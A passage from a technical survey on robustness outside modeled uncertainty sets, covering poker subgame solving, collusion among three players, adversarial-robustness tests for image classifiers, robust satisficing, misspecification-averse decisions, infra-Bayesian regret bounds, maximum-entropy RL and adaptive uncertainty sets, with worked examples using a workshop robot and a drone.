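Re-solving still relies on approximations. Before the opponent acts, the program models only a few possible future bets, so it may choose its own bet without considering that a $140 raise could follow. It can respond correctly to the raise, but by then it has already made its bet. The safeguard also needs a value for each of the opponent's hands, and the old strategy has no exact values for a bet it didn't include. Neural network estimates have errors, and the solver has only seconds to run.

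*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) constructs a small game in which the re-solved part has several equilibria that differ in exploitability in the original game. Even an exact solver may therefore return a more exploitable equilibrium unless the developer adds a rule for choosing among them.

### A third player

All of these methods rely on the equilibrium guarantee, which Johanson and colleagues state only for two-player zero-sum games. The guarantee can fail with three players, even if the model contains every legal move.

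Suppose three people each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that person pays each of them $1. If all three choose at random, everyone breaks even on average and nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. Now suppose two of them secretly agree to show the same side as each other every round. Neither can be the odd one out, while the third player, still choosing at random, is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of $1 per round.

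The partners use only heads and tails, as independent players could. If they pick their common side at random each round, the third player can't recover by changing strategy either. In poker, partners could also tell each other their cards or take turns raising to force a third player out of a pot. Adding bet sizes to the model doesn't account for this cooperation, because the model still treats the partners as separate opponents who choose independently and know only their own cards.

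## What tests of robustness to unforeseen attacks have shown

Unlike poker bets, the ways in which a photograph can differ from the ones an image classifier learned from appear in no rulebook. Papers on image classifiers still often report robustness to "unforeseen" attacks. The word can mean three things:

- **A new amount of a modeled change.** The designer allowed slip probabilities up to 0.10, and the real one is 0.30.
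- **A withheld kind of change.** The developers left it out of training, but the testers knew about it and wrote a program to produce it.
- **An unimagined kind of change.** Nobody had thought of it when the test took place, like the workshop robot's dead battery before anyone considered batteries.

A robustness test can include new amounts of a change and kinds of change withheld from training, but it can't include kinds that nobody has thought of. A good score on the withheld kinds is therefore evidence about unimagined ones only if we assume that future changes will resemble the tested ones.

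This induction is weak even under generous assumptions. Suppose a classifier copes with six withheld kinds of attack, drawn at random from all the kinds it will ever meet. Up to 39 percent of all kinds could still defeat it, because a classifier with that failure rate would pass six random tests 5 percent of the time. In practice the sample isn't random, because testers pick changes they know how to program, while an attacker looks for whichever change does the most damage.

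### Small changes to images

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns labels such as "dog" to pictures. Most research on attacks against classifiers uses a threat model called an Lp ball, which contains every image within some distance ε of the original. If rᵢ is the change in color value i, on a scale from 0 to 1, the usual distances are

L∞: the largest |rᵢ|
L2: √(Σ rᵢ²)
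L1: Σ |rᵢ|.

An L∞ limit of 8/255 lets the adversary change every value by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, as in some of the attacks on robots' observations. An L1 limit of 8 lets the adversary change eight values from 0 to 1, or 800 values by 0.01 each.

The standard defense is adversarial training. A program searches the ball for a damaging change to each training image, and the network learns from the altered image. This approximates a minimax policy with the ball as its uncertainty set.

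Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explain that researchers adopted such balls partly because a small enough change should not alter what a picture shows, so the original label should still be correct. A precise limit on the change also gives a computable measure of robustness, at least in principle. Like rectangular sets in robust MDPs, the ball makes the problem manageable. Carlini and colleagues call this threat model "highly limited", but argue that a classifier that fails inside the ball will almost certainly also fail against more realistic attackers.

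An L∞ ball of radius 8/255 can leave out changes that people barely notice, such as shifting the image by one pixel.

A ball can also be too large. With an L∞ limit of 0.5, the adversary can turn every picture into the same uniform gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Smaller balls can contain images whose true label has changed. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) used an L1 limit of 10 on MNIST, a collection of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits. That lets the adversary erase ten white pixels, which may be enough to open the top of a thinly drawn 9 and turn it into a 4. The test would still use "9" as the correct label and count "4" as an error.

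### Training on one kind of attack and testing on others

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test from six attacks that developers were supposed to leave out of training. They defined an unforeseen attack as one that the defense's designer does not know about and that leaves the image's true label unchanged.

One of the six is the L1 attack, and the others warp the image, alter its JPEG-compressed form, add fog or snow, or overlay a patterned texture called Gabor noise. For each attack, a program searches for the most damaging settings, such as the direction and brightness of the snowflakes. Light snow chosen this way caused more errors than heavy random snow, so a test with random weather would have missed these weaknesses.

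Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on photographs from 100 classes. They scored each network against an attack by adding up its accuracy at six attack strengths and dividing by the sum of the best accuracies they could reach by training against that attack. The score is a percentage, so 100 means the network did as well as networks trained against that attack. The limits in the table are in brightness levels from 0 to 255. An L2 limit of 2,400 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 6 levels.

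| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | L∞ score | Average score on the six withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ and L2, limits 8 and 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Training against L2 changes raised the average score on withheld attacks from 14.0 to 50.7. Scores improved substantially against every withheld attack except fog, even against warping and snow, which look nothing like L2 noise. Robustness therefore carries over between kinds of change. However, the average score is only about half of what training against each attack directly would achieve, and the L2 training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten points.

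Raising the L∞ limit in training from 4 to 16 improved the L∞ score by 17 points but lowered the average on withheld attacks by almost 5. A developer who tested only with L∞ attacks would have chosen the higher limit. Training against L∞ and L2 together took twice as much computation as training against L2 alone, and its best average was 50.9.

Some methods that use no adversary also helped. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image alterations, raised a standard network's average from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its ordinary accuracy. Training on about a billion extra images raised another network's average from 13.4 to 19.0.

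Testing only with weak attacks can make a network look more robust than it is. One network trained against L2 changes seemed to resist slight warping but failed when the warping was stronger. Attacks can also be too strong for a useful test. Kang and colleagues increased each attack's strength until even networks trained against it fell below 25 percent accuracy or the images began to confuse people. If people can't tell what an image shows, a classifier's "wrong" answer may not be an error, and the attack no longer fits the paper's definition.

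Kang and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive, and they advise developers not to train on the six attacks. Because the attacks are now public, they remain "unforeseen" only if developers follow that advice.

### When robustness to two kinds of change conflicts

Tramèr and Boneh prove that training against more kinds of change, an obvious remedy, can fail completely. Their proof uses artificial data that a classifier has to label +1 or −1, and the following numbers illustrate it.

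Each example contains 10,001 numbers. The first equals the label 95 percent of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other 10,000 is weakly correlated with the label and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a variance of 1. Their sum has a mean of 300 times the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 99.9 percent of the time.

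An L∞ adversary with a limit of 0.06 can shift every weak clue from a mean of 0.03 to −0.03, which makes their sum point to the wrong label, but it cannot change the sign of the first number. An L1 adversary with a limit of 2 can flip the first number from 1 to −1, but it can move the sum by at most 2. A classifier that uses only the first number therefore resists the L∞ attack, and one that uses only the sum resists the L1 attack.

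No classifier can resist both the L∞ attack and the L1 attack. An example whose first number is evidence for +1 and whose other numbers are evidence for −1 may be a true +1 after the L∞ attack or a true −1 after the L1 attack. The two attacks produce the same distribution of such examples, so any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other. The accuracies against the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100 percent. Always answering +1 reaches that limit, with 50 percent accuracy against each attack.

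Tramèr and Boneh point out that real images are far more complicated than this. They found a milder conflict on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. The table shows the percentage of images each network still classified correctly under attack.

| Training | L∞ attack | L1 attack | Worse of the two for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
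| L1 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Training against L1 changes gave considerable protection against L∞ changes, but training against L∞ changes gave much less protection against L1 changes. The network trained against both scored only 4 to 5 points lower than networks trained against one. The loss was larger on MNIST, where networks trained separately against L∞, L1 or L2 attacks kept between 72 and 91 percent accuracy against the attack they were trained on, while the best network trained against all three kept 52 percent.

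The MNIST tests also show how a weak attack can make robustness appear to carry over. A network trained against L∞ changes kept 78 percent accuracy under a standard L2 attack, which follows the gradient, the direction in which the network's error increases fastest. It kept only 14 percent under an L2 attack that does not use gradients. The network had learned to ignore small differences in brightness, which left the gradient attack with no gradient to follow. Like the first attack on the patched KataGo, the gradient attack missed an existing weakness.

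Attackers can also combine known changes. Tramèr and Boneh let an adversary use a fraction of its L∞ limit and a fraction of its limit on rotating and shifting the image, with the fractions adding up to at most one. Accuracy fell from 65.7 to 56.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8 to 62.6 percent on MNIST, although the networks were trained against both kinds of change separately. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1 to 58.0 percent.

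*AEGIS* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on cameras, calls such combinations "zero-day" attacks. In computer security, a zero-day attack exploits a weakness that the defenders do not yet know about. Mixing known noise with a known distortion produces a new combination, but it does not test kinds of change that the tester has not imagined.

### A bound on the loss from unknown attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when training against a known attack limits the damage from an unknown one. S(x) is the set of versions of image x that the known attacker can produce, and T(x) is the set that the unknown attacker can produce. They assumed that T(x) contains all of S(x) and more. The loss measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. L_S and L_T are the highest losses within S(x) and T(x), averaged over images.

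The first part of a network, h, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The variation V(h, T) is the largest distance between the features of any two images in T(x), averaged over all x. Dai and colleagues prove that

L_T − L_S ≤ c × V(h, T),

where c limits how fast the loss can change as the features change. For each original image, the worst image in S(x) and the worst image in T(x) both belong to T(x), so their features differ by at most the largest distance in T(x). Multiplying this distance by c limits the difference in loss, and averaging over all images gives the bound.

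The developer cannot calculate V(h, T) without knowing T. The paper therefore adds an assumption that there is an increasing function s, with s(v) going to zero as v does, such that

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

for every network the developer might train. If s(v) = 3v and c = 1, for example, a network with a variation of 0.2 under the known attack can lose at most 0.6 more under the unknown one. Reducing the known variation then also reduces the limit on the unknown loss, even if nobody knows s exactly.

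The assumption that links the known attack to the unknown one can fail. Suppose the known attack changes only brightness and the unknown one also rotates the image. A network that ignores brightness has a known variation of zero, but rotation may still change its features a lot. If the developer might train such a network, no function s can satisfy the assumption. Dai and colleagues prove that a suitable s exists for Lp attacks if h is linear and, unlike the network in this example, does not respond far more strongly to some changes than to others.

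For nonlinear networks, the paper reports measurements but no proof. It compares the known and unknown variation of 315 saved versions of 15 networks. In every comparison, a straight line with a fairly small slope was enough to serve as s, the bound on unknown variation in terms of known variation. All the comparisons were between L∞ and L2 attacks.

The bound suggests adding a penalty for variation to adversarial training. The table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, first without the penalty and then with it. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under the known attack, stronger L∞ and L2 attacks, small spatial distortions, and color changes.

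| Network and known attack | Unaltered images | Known attack | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, L∞ | 82.8 to 72.9 | 47.5 to 48.8 | 2.5 to 12.6 |
| ResNet-18, L2 | 88.5 to 85.2 | 66.7 to 67.4 | 0.3 to 11.8 |
| Wide ResNet, L∞ | 85.9 to 72.7 | 49.9 to 49.9 | 1.1 to 14.7 |

The penalty helped in every row, and accuracy under the known attack did not fall. However, the first network still misclassified seven out of eight images under at least one attack, and its accuracy on unaltered images dropped by ten points. The largest gain was against spatial distortion, a withheld kind of change, where accuracy rose from 0.8 to 34.4 percent for the network in the second row. The stronger L∞ and L2 attacks partly tested larger amounts of a familiar kind of change.

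Dai and colleagues got higher scores, up to 28.8 percent against a similar set of attacks, by combining the penalty with a training method that uses an approximate measure of how different two images look to people. They note that this training already covers a large portion of the attacks in the test, so some of that robustness is not to unforeseen attacks. They also warn that their bound can be loose and may predict actual losses poorly.

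### Newer tests and repeated updates

The figures from 2019 and 2022 describe older networks, but papers from 2025 still report that adversarial training transfers poorly to new kinds of attack. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) start from this result and propose that developers update a classifier whenever someone discovers a new attack. They set one limit on the loss from known attacks and a looser limit for attacks so new that the developer has not had time to respond.

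Their new bound does not assume that the unknown attack can do everything the known one can. The difference in loss between the two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of two averages, plus a term for sampling error. Each average measures how far one of the attacks can move the network's outputs. One average still depends on the unknown attack, so a developer cannot calculate the bound before that attack appears.

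In experiments that introduced attacks one after another, a penalty based on this bound raised accuracy against the worst of three attacks by about 5.5 points. Each update used a tenth as many passes through the training data as the original training. Repeated updates suit a service whose operator can replace the classifier quickly, but they don't protect the first victims of a new attack.

Another approach, adversarial purification, tries to remove the alteration before the classifier processes the image. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that purification carries over to unseen kinds of attack better than adversarial training does. In the same comparison, adversarial training does better when the attacks differ but stay within the same limit. The paper proposes a purification method, so independent tests would be stronger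 evidence. It also reports that accuracy dropped significantly when a purification model trained on CIFAR-10 was used to clean images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes.

These tests are more informative when the withheld attacks differ more from the training attacks. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained a detector on one of eight attacks and tested it on the others as "unknown attacks". A detector trained on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple attack, averaged 99.8 percent accuracy on other gradient-based attacks, most of which are variants of FGSM. The detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 84.4 percent on TIPIM, the least similar attack, and 99.25 percent on the others.

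*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses a longer list, with 23 kinds of change and six image datasets. If these kinds were a random sample, a classifier that handled all 23 could still fail on up to 12 percent of kinds. But 12 of the 23 come from running four attack programs on each of three Lp balls, so the list provides less varied evidence than 23 unrelated kinds would. The paper acknowledges that all its changes are computer-generated and that results on real ones may differ.

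### Judging a defense by its own threat model

Carlini and colleagues propose that an attack refutes a claim of robustness only if it stays within the defense's stated threat model. If a paper claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an L∞ attack that exceeds this L2 limit is useful research but "not a break of the defense".

The main argument for requiring a stated threat model is that it makes claims testable. Without one, a defense's developer can dismiss any successful attack as unfair, or a critic can refute the defense trivially by replacing the whole picture. With a stated limit, others can search for a counterexample within it. A deliberate search can also find failures that random testing would miss. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials. They add that a powerful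 adversary's inability to make a system fail is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't either. That inference is sound only for random changes that the adversary could have made.

One argument against the rule is that real attackers do not follow it. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ads. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that malware authors don't need to keep their changes small, because a malicious program only has to keep working while it evades detection. The rule also lets a developer avoid refutation by choosing a narrow threat model.

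Both arguments are right, because they address different questions. The rule determines whether a paper's claim is true, but someone deciding whether to use the classifier also needs to know which changes to expect in its inputs. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this when they say an attack outside the threat model can show that a system has limited practical use.

A stated threat model can also cover attacks that nobody has yet carried out. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) presents a defense against such a family of attacks. The size of an attack is Σ |rᵢ|ᵖ, where rᵢ is the change to the i-th value and p is between 0 and 1. With p = 1/2, changing one value by 1 has size 1, while changing four values by 0.25 each has size 2, so a fixed limit on size allows more total change when it is concentrated in a few values.

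Their method limits the change in each of the classifier's scores to a fixed amount, say 0.1, per unit of cost. If the leading label scores 0.8 and the next one 0.2, the second cannot overtake the first until the cost reaches 0.6/(2 × 0.1) = 3. The answer therefore stays the same if an attacker completely changes any two color values, regardless of the program used to choose them.

Making a CIFAR-10 image one brightness level lighter changes 3,072 values by 1/255 each, which counts as about 192 under the rule. Few people would notice the difference, but the guarantee does not cover it. If the classifier mislabeled the lighter image, the user would have the wrong label, but the defense would still count as unbroken.

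## Methods that promise something outside the set

Several methods try to keep a guarantee from ending abruptly at the edge of the uncertainty set. Some let the guarantee weaken gradually outside the set, and others work with incomplete models or revise the set while the agent is running. Each method relies on another assumption in place of the set, and the guarantee fails if that assumption is wrong.

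### Losses that grow with distance

Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006), in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, give the example of a communication network. It would cost too much to build one that handles rare surges with the same short delays as everyday traffic, but losing part of the surge traffic completely would also be bad. They therefore treat U as the normal range of conditions and limit how fast performance may get worse outside it. Written for rewards, the requirement is

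expected reward ≥ σ − α × (distance from the actual conditions to U).

The guarantee must hold under all possible conditions, including those outside the uncertainty set U. The designer chooses α, the largest acceptable loss in performance per unit of distance from U, and then looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed performance inside U, σ. Inside U the distance is zero, so σ is an ordinary worst-case guarantee. With no limit on α, the problem becomes the usual minimax problem. Ben-Tal and colleagues call their version the comprehensive robust counterpart. The simulation lemma also bounds losses by distance, but its general bound is the same for every policy, whereas here the designer looks for a policy whose losses grow slowly.

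For the workshop robot, let U contain slip probabilities p from 0.05 to 0.10. If the robot always takes the short route, it loses 60 per unit of p. With α = 30, it may take the short route on only half of its trips, chosen at random, and σ falls from 4 to 3.

Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, do without U. Their method starts from the observed distribution P̂ and a target reward τ, which must be achievable under P̂. It then finds the policy with the smallest k for which

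τ − (expected reward under P) ≤ k × (distance from P to P̂)

holds for every distribution P. Long and colleagues argue that a target is easier to choose than the radius of an uncertainty set, because it is in the same units as the objective.

If the robot has slipped on 75 of 1,000 crossings, the best policy under P̂ earns 5.5 per trip. With a target of 4, the method sends the robot along the short route on four trips out of seven. Its reward under P̂ is then exactly 4, and k is about 34, compared with 58 if it always takes the short route. The table shows the average reward per trip under several conditions. In the last column, the battery fails on 20 percent of trips along the long route.

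| Policy | p = 0.075 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.30 | p = 0.075, bad battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax for p from 0.05 to 0.10 (always short) | 5.5 | 4 | −8 | 5.5 |
| Comprehensive counterpart, α = 30 | 3.8 | 3 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Robust satisficing, τ = 4 | 4 | 3.1 | −3.7 | −0.5 |
| Always long | 2 | 2 | 2 | −8.4 |

Both new policies reduce the loss after an oil spill by more than half, but they earn lower rewards on a normal floor. They also make the robot more vulnerable to the bad battery, because they send it by the long route more often. In the last column p has not changed, so the conditions are at distance zero from the model. The two methods guaranteed rewards of at least 3 and 4 there, and both guarantees fail.

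If the designer adds battery failure to the possible outcomes and counts changes in both probabilities equally, the conditions in the last column are at distance 0.2. Robust satisficing then guarantees 4 − 34.3 × 0.2, or about −2.9, and the actual result of −0.5 is better. But this depends on the measure of distance. With the KL divergence, the distance would be infinite and the formula would allow any loss. Long and colleagues mainly use the Wasserstein distance, which avoids this problem but still needs a list of possible outcomes. Ben-Tal and colleagues likewise promise nothing for data that are not "physically possible". Even for an outcome on the list, the guarantee is useful only if the distance to it is small under the chosen measure.

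Robust satisficing can also lead to decisions that no choice of α or radius would obviously suggest. Long and colleagues consider a company that stocks goods at several locations before it knows the demand. Ordering a unit in advance costs 1, and an emergency order costs 2. Suppose there are ten locations, each with a demand of at most 8, and the uncertainty set limits total demand to 8. The minimax decision is to order nothing, because all the demand may occur at one location and leave most of the stock unused. Its worst-case cost within the set is 16. With a nominal demand of zero and a target cost of 40, robust satisficing orders 4 units for every location. Compared with ordering nothing, this costs more if a single location needs 8 units (48 versus 16), but less if all ten do (120 versus 160), which is far outside the set.

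Long and colleagues also prove a statistical guarantee. If the data are independent samples from the real distribution and extreme values are rare enough, then for any fixed r above zero, the probability that the expected cost exceeds τ + kr shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. The constants in this bound are hard to estimate, and a guarantee based on a workshop's July data still does not cover January. *Robust Satisficing MDPs* (Ruan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to decisions over many steps.

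Researchers at RAND use the same term differently in long-term policy analysis, where they look for plans that do acceptably well in many possible futures. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask whether that rule seems plausible only because people tacitly assign probabilities to the futures. A similar question applies to methods that use distance from P̂. A designer who accepts large losses far from P̂ presumably thinks such conditions are unlikely, but the formula does not imply that they are.

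### A price for leaving the models

Economists have studied what people should do if they suspect that all their models are wrong. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, start from a set Q of "structured" models, which have some scientific or practical motivation. Standard theory assumes that one of them is correct. They drop this assumption and also consider every other probability distribution, at a cost that grows with its distance from Q. In a version they credit to Hansen and Thomas Sargent, the value of an action is

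V = min over all p of [ expected return under p + λ × min over q in Q of KL(p, q) ].

The adversary can now choose any distribution p, but the formula adds a penalty to the return if p is outside Q. Leaving Q therefore helps the adversary only if it lowers the return by more than the penalty. A small λ reduces the penalty for distributions far from Q, which suits a decision maker who greatly fears misspecification. If λ is infinite, the adversary never leaves Q, and the rule is ordinary max-min. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call such a decision maker "misspecification neutral".

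Suppose Q again contains slip probabilities from 0.05 to 0.10.

| λ | Value of the short route | Slip probability the adversary picks |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 4 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 3.1 | 0.13 |
| 96 | 2.0 | 0.17 |
| 50 | −0.4 | 0.27 |

The long route has a value of 2 for every λ, so the robot switches to it when λ falls below about 96.

The formula also implies a guarantee outside Q. Since V is a minimum over all distributions, the expected return under any p is at least V − λ × (the KL distance of p from Q). For p = 0.30, the distance is 0.154. With λ = 50, the short route is guaranteed at least −8.1, close to its actual return of −8. With λ = 200, the guarantee is only −27.6. A smaller λ lowers the guarantee inside Q but makes it fall more slowly outside, as a smaller α does in the comprehensive counterpart.

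Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive the cost function from axioms about the decision maker's preferences, which take the form of two rankings of actions. The first places one action above another only if it does better for every structured model, even after allowing for errors in that model. This leaves many pairs unranked. The second must rank every pair, and does so cautiously. The axioms justify the form of the criterion, but they can't establish that the real environment is close to Q or which λ is right for a particular floor.

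For the long route, λ makes no difference because no model in Q includes a dead battery. However small λ is, the KL divergence gives the adversary an infinite penalty for battery failure. Lowering λ, like widening the slip interval, makes the robot rely even more on its battery. The general criterion allows other measures of distance, so a designer who lists battery failure as an outcome could give it a finite penalty.

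Criteria between the average and the worst case are also harder to compute with in problems with many steps. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats the transition probabilities as random and evaluates a policy by applying a risk measure to its uncertain return. Under the paper's assumptions, including that the risk measure depends only on the probability distribution of the return, Bellman-type equations work in general only for the average, the worst case and the best case. A designer who wants something in between has to add information to the state, use another kind of algorithm, or apply the risk measure separately at each step.

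A method that adds uncertainty about the probabilities of the models can also reduce to one with an ordinary uncertainty set, as it did with Wasserstein balls around whole models. According to Grand-Clément, this happens because only the mean of the transition probabilities affects the expected return when the environment draws new ones at each step.

### Hypotheses about part of the environment

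A model of the whole world would be too large for any agent to learn. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) therefore lets a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. This continues what Kosoy calls infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. One example is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how it moves and handles objects, but the best anyone can specify for the people around it is a range of possible behavior.

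Formally, a hypothesis M gives each action a a convex set M(a) of distributions over what the agent may observe next. An environment is consistent with M if the actual distribution is always in M(a), whatever happened before. Within those limits the environment can behave arbitrarily, and it can react to the agent's past actions. The value v(M) is the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew M. The regret over T rounds is

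T × v(M) − (expected total reward),

in the worst environment consistent with M. The agent starts with a class of hypotheses and does not know which of them are true. If its regret grows more slowly than T for every hypothesis in the class, its average reward eventually reaches at least the value of the best true one, or comes arbitrarily close to it.

Suppose a courier robot chooses each day between a corridor and a yard, and earns 1 if it arrives on time. One hypothesis is that the corridor gets the robot there on time with probability at least 0.8 every day, with no constraint on what happens in the yard. If this hypothesis is true, the robot's long-run average reward will be at least about 0.8, even if people block the yard whenever the robot has started to rely on it. If the yard always works but no hypothesis in the class includes this, the guarantee is still only 0.8.

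The class must contain a hypothesis that is both true and useful. "The corridor works with probability at least zero" is always true, but its value is zero. The hypothesis must also stay true. If the robot's own weight cracks the corridor floor on the third day and makes it permanently unusable, the hypothesis that the corridor works with probability at least 0.8 was false from the beginning. Repeated rounds do not protect an agent from irreversible damage unless some hypothesis accounts for it.

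Learning can also take a long time. For tasks divided into T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy prove that total regret is at most about

H × √(S³AT),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With ten steps, ten states and four actions, this limits the average regret to 1 per episode, out of a possible 10, only after 400,000 episodes. An agent may learn much faster in practice, since the formula is an upper limit. The bound improves on an earlier one for large T: running 1,000 times as many episodes lowers the average by a factor of about 32 instead of 10. However, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve a comparable bound.

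The benchmark for the agent is v(M) because a more ambitious one would be impossible to meet. Researchers often compare an agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight, but in some robust MDPs, regret by that standard must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

### A robust set that nobody chose

Some training methods provide robustness against an uncertainty set that their users never specified. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards an agent both for good results and for keeping its actions random. At each step, it adds α times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities to the reward, where α is a weight the designer chooses and entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. Eysenbach and Levine prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that this training also solves certain robust problems, and they derive the uncertainty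 sets it implies.

One set contains changed rewards. Suppose an agent chooses once between actions with rewards 2 and 1, and α = 1. Maximum-entropy training makes it choose the first action 73 percent of the time. If d₁ and d₂ are the amounts by which an adversary lowers the two rewards, and a negative d means an increase, the set has the form

exp(d₁) + exp(d₂) ≤ C.

With C = 2, the original rewards are just inside the set, so the adversary can lower one reward only by raising the other. The random policy guarantees an average of about 1.62, while always choosing the first action guarantees about 1.31. But if both rewards fall by 0.1, the sum is 2.21, which exceeds C, so this small and ordinary change is outside the set. A larger C would include it. The random policy would still be the best choice, but every policy's guarantee would fall by the same amount.

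The result for changed dynamics needs a different training reward. To get a guarantee for reward r over T steps, the designer must train the agent on

(1/T) × ln r + (entropy of the next state),

where r has to be positive. Eysenbach and Levine call this a pessimistic reward. The second term can be difficult to compute because it depends on the environment's dynamics. If the amount of randomness is the same everywhere, the designer can ignore it. Anyone who trains on r itself gets no guarantee for r from this theorem, only one for some other reward.

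The set of dynamics depends on the ratio p/p̃, where p is a transition's probability in training and p̃ its probability in the changed environment. For each state the agent visits, the method sums this ratio over all actions and next states and takes the logarithm. The total of these logarithms over an episode must, on average, stay within a budget, and the adversary can use most of that budget in a few states. The budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy, so a more random policy has a larger budget. In an example with Gaussian noise, the set includes dynamics with a larger noise variance and a constant push, and the largest permitted push grows with the square root of the remaining budget.

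If a next state was impossible in training, p is zero and this ratio is zero, so the adversary can add that transition as long as enough probability remains for the old ones. A KL ball around the training model would exclude it. If the adversary instead makes a previously possible transition impossible, p̃ is zero and the ratio is infinite, so a solid wall across a path the agent might take is outside the set.

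Eysenbach and Levine nevertheless found that maximum-entropy agents often coped with new walls. In one simulation, a robot learned to push a puck to a goal with no obstacles in the way. The standard agent always used the same route and almost always hit a wall added later. The maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes, some of which still worked. These results are evidence that varied behavior can help outside the set, but the theorem does not explain them.

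They also trained agents to insert a peg into a hole and searched for the worst displacement of the hole. Both agents succeeded almost every time after small displacements. Only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded at 1.5 and 2 centimeters, and neither succeeded at larger displacements. In tests with changed masses, maximum-entropy training with a large α performed at least as well as two earlier methods that train against an adversary.

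Many practitioners already use maximum-entropy training, so they can get this robustness with little extra work. But it requires a fairly large entropy coefficient α, and the disturbances it covers may not resemble the ones they expect. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the method may not be robust over the more common KL and H-infinity sets.

### Detecting a change in time

An agent can also revise its uncertainty set as it acts. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduces one such agent, called SIRSA. At the start of each task, SIRSA receives a set of possible values for quantities such as mass and friction. Several neural networks then estimate these values from the agent's recent experience. The average of their estimates becomes the center of a new set, and the spread determines its width. The policy takes this set as an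 input and is trained to perform well in the least favorable part of it.

In one test, the researchers deliberately gave the agent an initial set that excluded the true values, which lay 1.25 to 2 times as far from the set's center as its edge. As this distance grew, policies that relied on the given set generally declined faster than SIRSA. A simpler method that estimated the values but optimized average performance also declined more slowly than those policies, so the advantage probably came more from estimation than from caution.

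These tests changed only quantities that the networks had been trained to estimate, using true values that the researchers supplied. The agent could detect that its body was heavier than the initial set allowed. But it had no estimate for a scratched camera lens, so the method would have had nothing to correct in that case.

A change also has to be detectable before it does harm. Xie and colleagues show this with a simulated point that moves around an obstacle. When the point's speed was uncertain, one step was enough to estimate it, and the method that estimated the uncertain value did better than a robust policy with a fixed set. When the obstacle's size was uncertain, only touching the obstacle revealed it, which reduced the reward, and the robust policy did better.

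SIRSA combines the two approaches. In a task where a robot arm must choose a hole for a peg of unknown size, SIRSA had an average worst-case score of 83, compared with 74 for the estimation method and 71 for the fixed-set policy. The arm could quickly learn how strongly it responded to commands but not the size of the peg, so it needed to be cautious about the peg's size.

The workshop robot would have a similar problem after an oil spill. Suppose it switches to the long route after three slips. At p = 0.30, it would make ten trips on average before switching, with a total expected reward of −80, compared with 20 for ten trips by the long route. The loss hardly matters if the robot works for years, but if a single slip destroys it, the first evidence of the spill comes too late. A sensor that measures wheel grip at the edge of the patch could warn the robot before it slips.

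The time a flying robot has left to respond depends on the size of the unexpected disturbance. Suppose a one-kilogram drone can resist sideways gusts of up to 2 newtons with its normal controller and 4 newtons with an emergency controller. It compares its measured acceleration with the predicted one and takes half a second to detect that a gust exceeds the normal limit. A gust of 3 newtons pushes it 12.5 centimeters sideways before the emergency controller takes over and another 12.5 before it stops, so it needs 25 centimeters of clearance from the nearest wall. For a gust of 3.5 newtons it needs 75 centimeters, and at 4 newtons or more the emergency controller cannot stop it. The designer therefore has to assume a maximum gust to decide how close to a wall the drone may fly, and the in-flight check works only up to that limit.
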